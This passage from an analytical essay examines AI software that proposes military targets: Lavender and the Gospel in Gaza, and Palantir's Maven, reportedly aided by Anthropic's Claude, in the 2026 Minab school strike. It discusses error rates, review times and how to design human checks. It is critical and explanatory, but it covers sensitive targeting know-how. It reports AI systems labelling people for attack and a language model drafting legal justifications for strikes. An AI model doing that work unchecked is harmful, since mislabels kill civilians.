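ials could justify using the profile drone more widely in open country if they showed that it misidentifies fewer vehicles than trained operators who see the same pictures. The results would soon be out of date, because the enemy adapts. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the recognition software. The results also would not settle whether to use the drone in the village, where it might recognise a launcher perfectly and fail to notice the family beside it.

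### Software that launches nothing

Software that proposes targets does not carry out attacks. A person approves the proposal and a crew or another weapon attacks the target, so the software falls outside any definition that covers only systems that engage targets without human intervention. DiNapoli sees this as a regulatory gap and argues that the US Department of Defense should require meaningful human control over the development of targets as well as their selection and engagement.

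"Find targets faster" is too brief a statement of the function. A fuller one might read: "From the intelligence we hold, list sites that we may lawfully attack, with the evidence for each and its date, in order of military value. Remove a site when the evidence no longer supports it." The second sentence is easy to forget, and a designer who leaves it out may build a system that adds targets in minutes but relies on someone remembering to remove them.

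The steps are to collect the data, combine them, label a person or place, rank the results, review them, approve an attack and check again before it happens. Labelling is the critical step because once the software has labelled a place a "military compound", later reviewers are likely to discuss when to attack it and with which weapon, and a crew receives only the coordinates. The software may therefore determine what the target is, which every later decision depends on, even if it never fires a weapon.

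### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of such software is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Israel's war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about a person's link to Hamas in about 90 per cent of cases, and that the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the data behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

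The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

In both accounts, people made the decisions with help from software. The accounts differ on what those people did. The rules may have required an independent examination while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it, so the military's statement of its rules does not refute the officers' testimony. But that testimony is anonymous, and outsiders have no logs to check it against. The error rate, the review time and the number of names are therefore unverified claims by insiders.

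If the figures are accurate, the review could hardly catch any mistakes. If one name in ten was wrong and the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. The officers said these included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once been a militant's. Many of these people are men, so checking the target's sex would not reveal the mistake. If a list of 1,000 names had 100 wrong ones and 5 of those belonged to women, the check would catch only those 5, while the careful reviewer in the earlier example caught 70.

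To catch such errors, a reviewer would need the evidence behind the label, such as when the phone last changed hands. A camera can show that someone is a man but not that he belongs to an armed group. People are therefore much harder for this software to classify than buildings or radars, and reviewers need more time to check each one. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes a name, the work would take about 770 shifts, or roughly 26 days for 30 officers working one shift a day. A large army could assign that many officers, although ten minutes might still be too short.

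The second Israeli system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. The Israeli military said on its website that the Gospel gives recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely.

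Complete agreement between the analyst and the software is a poor goal for a check. It could mean that the software is always right or that the analyst always defers to it, and in either case the analyst prevents no mistakes. An army that wants a working check should look at the disagreements and find out who was right.

OKO.press reports that officers in Gaza often had only seconds to approve or reject what the systems displayed, although formally a human decided. The article adds that the human's presence can protect the army as an institution, because the operator becomes responsible for violations. This is again a moral crumple zone, in which the operator who had 20 seconds to decide takes the blame instead of whoever judged that to be enough time.

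### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

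The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Military Times, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. With the help of Anthropic's Claude model, it also ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said that AI helped people process information quickly and that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

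The causes are less certain because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials familiar with it described the findings to Bloomberg, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises them. US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

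Former military officials, however, told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Anyone who noticed an anomaly could have asked for computer vision to be used to compare the pictures more closely, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

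The two accounts are compatible, because software can recommend a site that people put on a list years earlier. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Nobody has established that the recommendation affected the strike. The reporting also does not establish that software decided by itself to attack a school. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

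As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the right information existed before the attack. It was in the 2019 note, in the satellite pictures and on the school's website. A reviewer who had an hour and could read only the main database could have approved the strike in good faith.

Lack of time may still have contributed. The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal reported that Maven had reduced weeks of work by 2,000 analysts to a few hours' work by about 20 people, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary. If those 20 had split the first day's 1,000 targets between them and checked them all in an eight-hour shift, they would have had under ten minutes for each. This calculation is only a warning, because lawyers and commanders may have checked targets as well, and staff had approved many of them long before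 the war. But even when software proposes targets faster, checks such as phoning someone who knows the neighbourhood take as long as before.

### The role for the reviewer

The people who use software that proposes targets need to do more than give final approval. They also need to take part in the labelling, where the critical mistakes arise, and to check again just before the attack.

| Step | Human role | Time | Attention | Information | Remaining weakness |
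|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Analysts date, correct and remove entries | Months or years | A fixed share of the working week | Notes and images from every relevant database | Nobody may notice a change |
| Label | Software suggests, and an analyst decides from the evidence | Minutes for a radar, perhaps hours for a person | A limited number of cases per shift | The sources, their age, and anything that counts against the label | Several sources may repeat one mistake |
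| Rank | Commander sets the priorities and software sorts | Hours | Little | Why a target ranks high, and what the software left out | A high rank can look like proof |
| Approve | Commander decides on each target with legal advice | As long as trials show is necessary | No quota of approvals | Expected civilian harm, military value and the analyst's doubts | Approval can become routine |
| Check again | A different person tries to show that the target is wrong | The last day, or the last hours | A fresh reviewer | New images beside old ones, and public sources | People may arrive after the last image |
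| Assess | Investigators record what the attack hit | Days or weeks | Separate from those who approved it | Images, witnesses and the full record of the decision | The truth about rejected targets often stays unknown |

At the labelling step, the analyst should record a conclusion before seeing the software's label. Likewise, if a language model drafts the legal justification, the lawyer should record their own reasons before reading the draft, because a draft justifying an attack on a mislabelled school would read just as well as one for a barracks.

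Software could do more at the second check. People are slow at comparing satellite pictures from different years, and Albergotti suggests that a closer look at the images, or an internet search, could have prevented the disaster. A program that searches for reasons to remove a target would speed up this work, which the statement of the function tends to leave out. It would not replace the reviewer, because it could also miss a school that has no website and whose playground is under trees.

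The number of reviewers has to limit the number of targets. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight hours each. An army with 20 reviewers should approve no more than about 320 targets a day, unless it has already checked the others and their information is still current. Commanders will dislike this limit on the first day of a war, when surprise matters most, but they can avoid most of it by keeping their lists up to date in peacetime. They could have done this in Minab at any time for almost a decade.

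The limit should be even stricter for software that marks people. An army should not attack anyone based on a label that a reviewer cannot trace back to its evidence. The case against the Israeli military's use of Lavender would be much weaker if the military published logs showing that analysts spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name and rejected many of the wrong ones. If the logs instead confirmed the officers' account, the military's rule about independent examination would have failed in practice.

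The Pentagon's inquiry could change the priorities for a system like Maven. Connecting the databases comes first if the reviewers never saw the 2019 note, but a limit on targets per reviewer matters more if they had it on their screens and no time to read it. If trials found that reviewers with all the evidence and enough time still caught no more wrong labels than the software did alone, the army could no longer present their review as protection for civilians. It might keep human approval for legal or moral reasons, but it would have to find better intelligence or not attack those targets.
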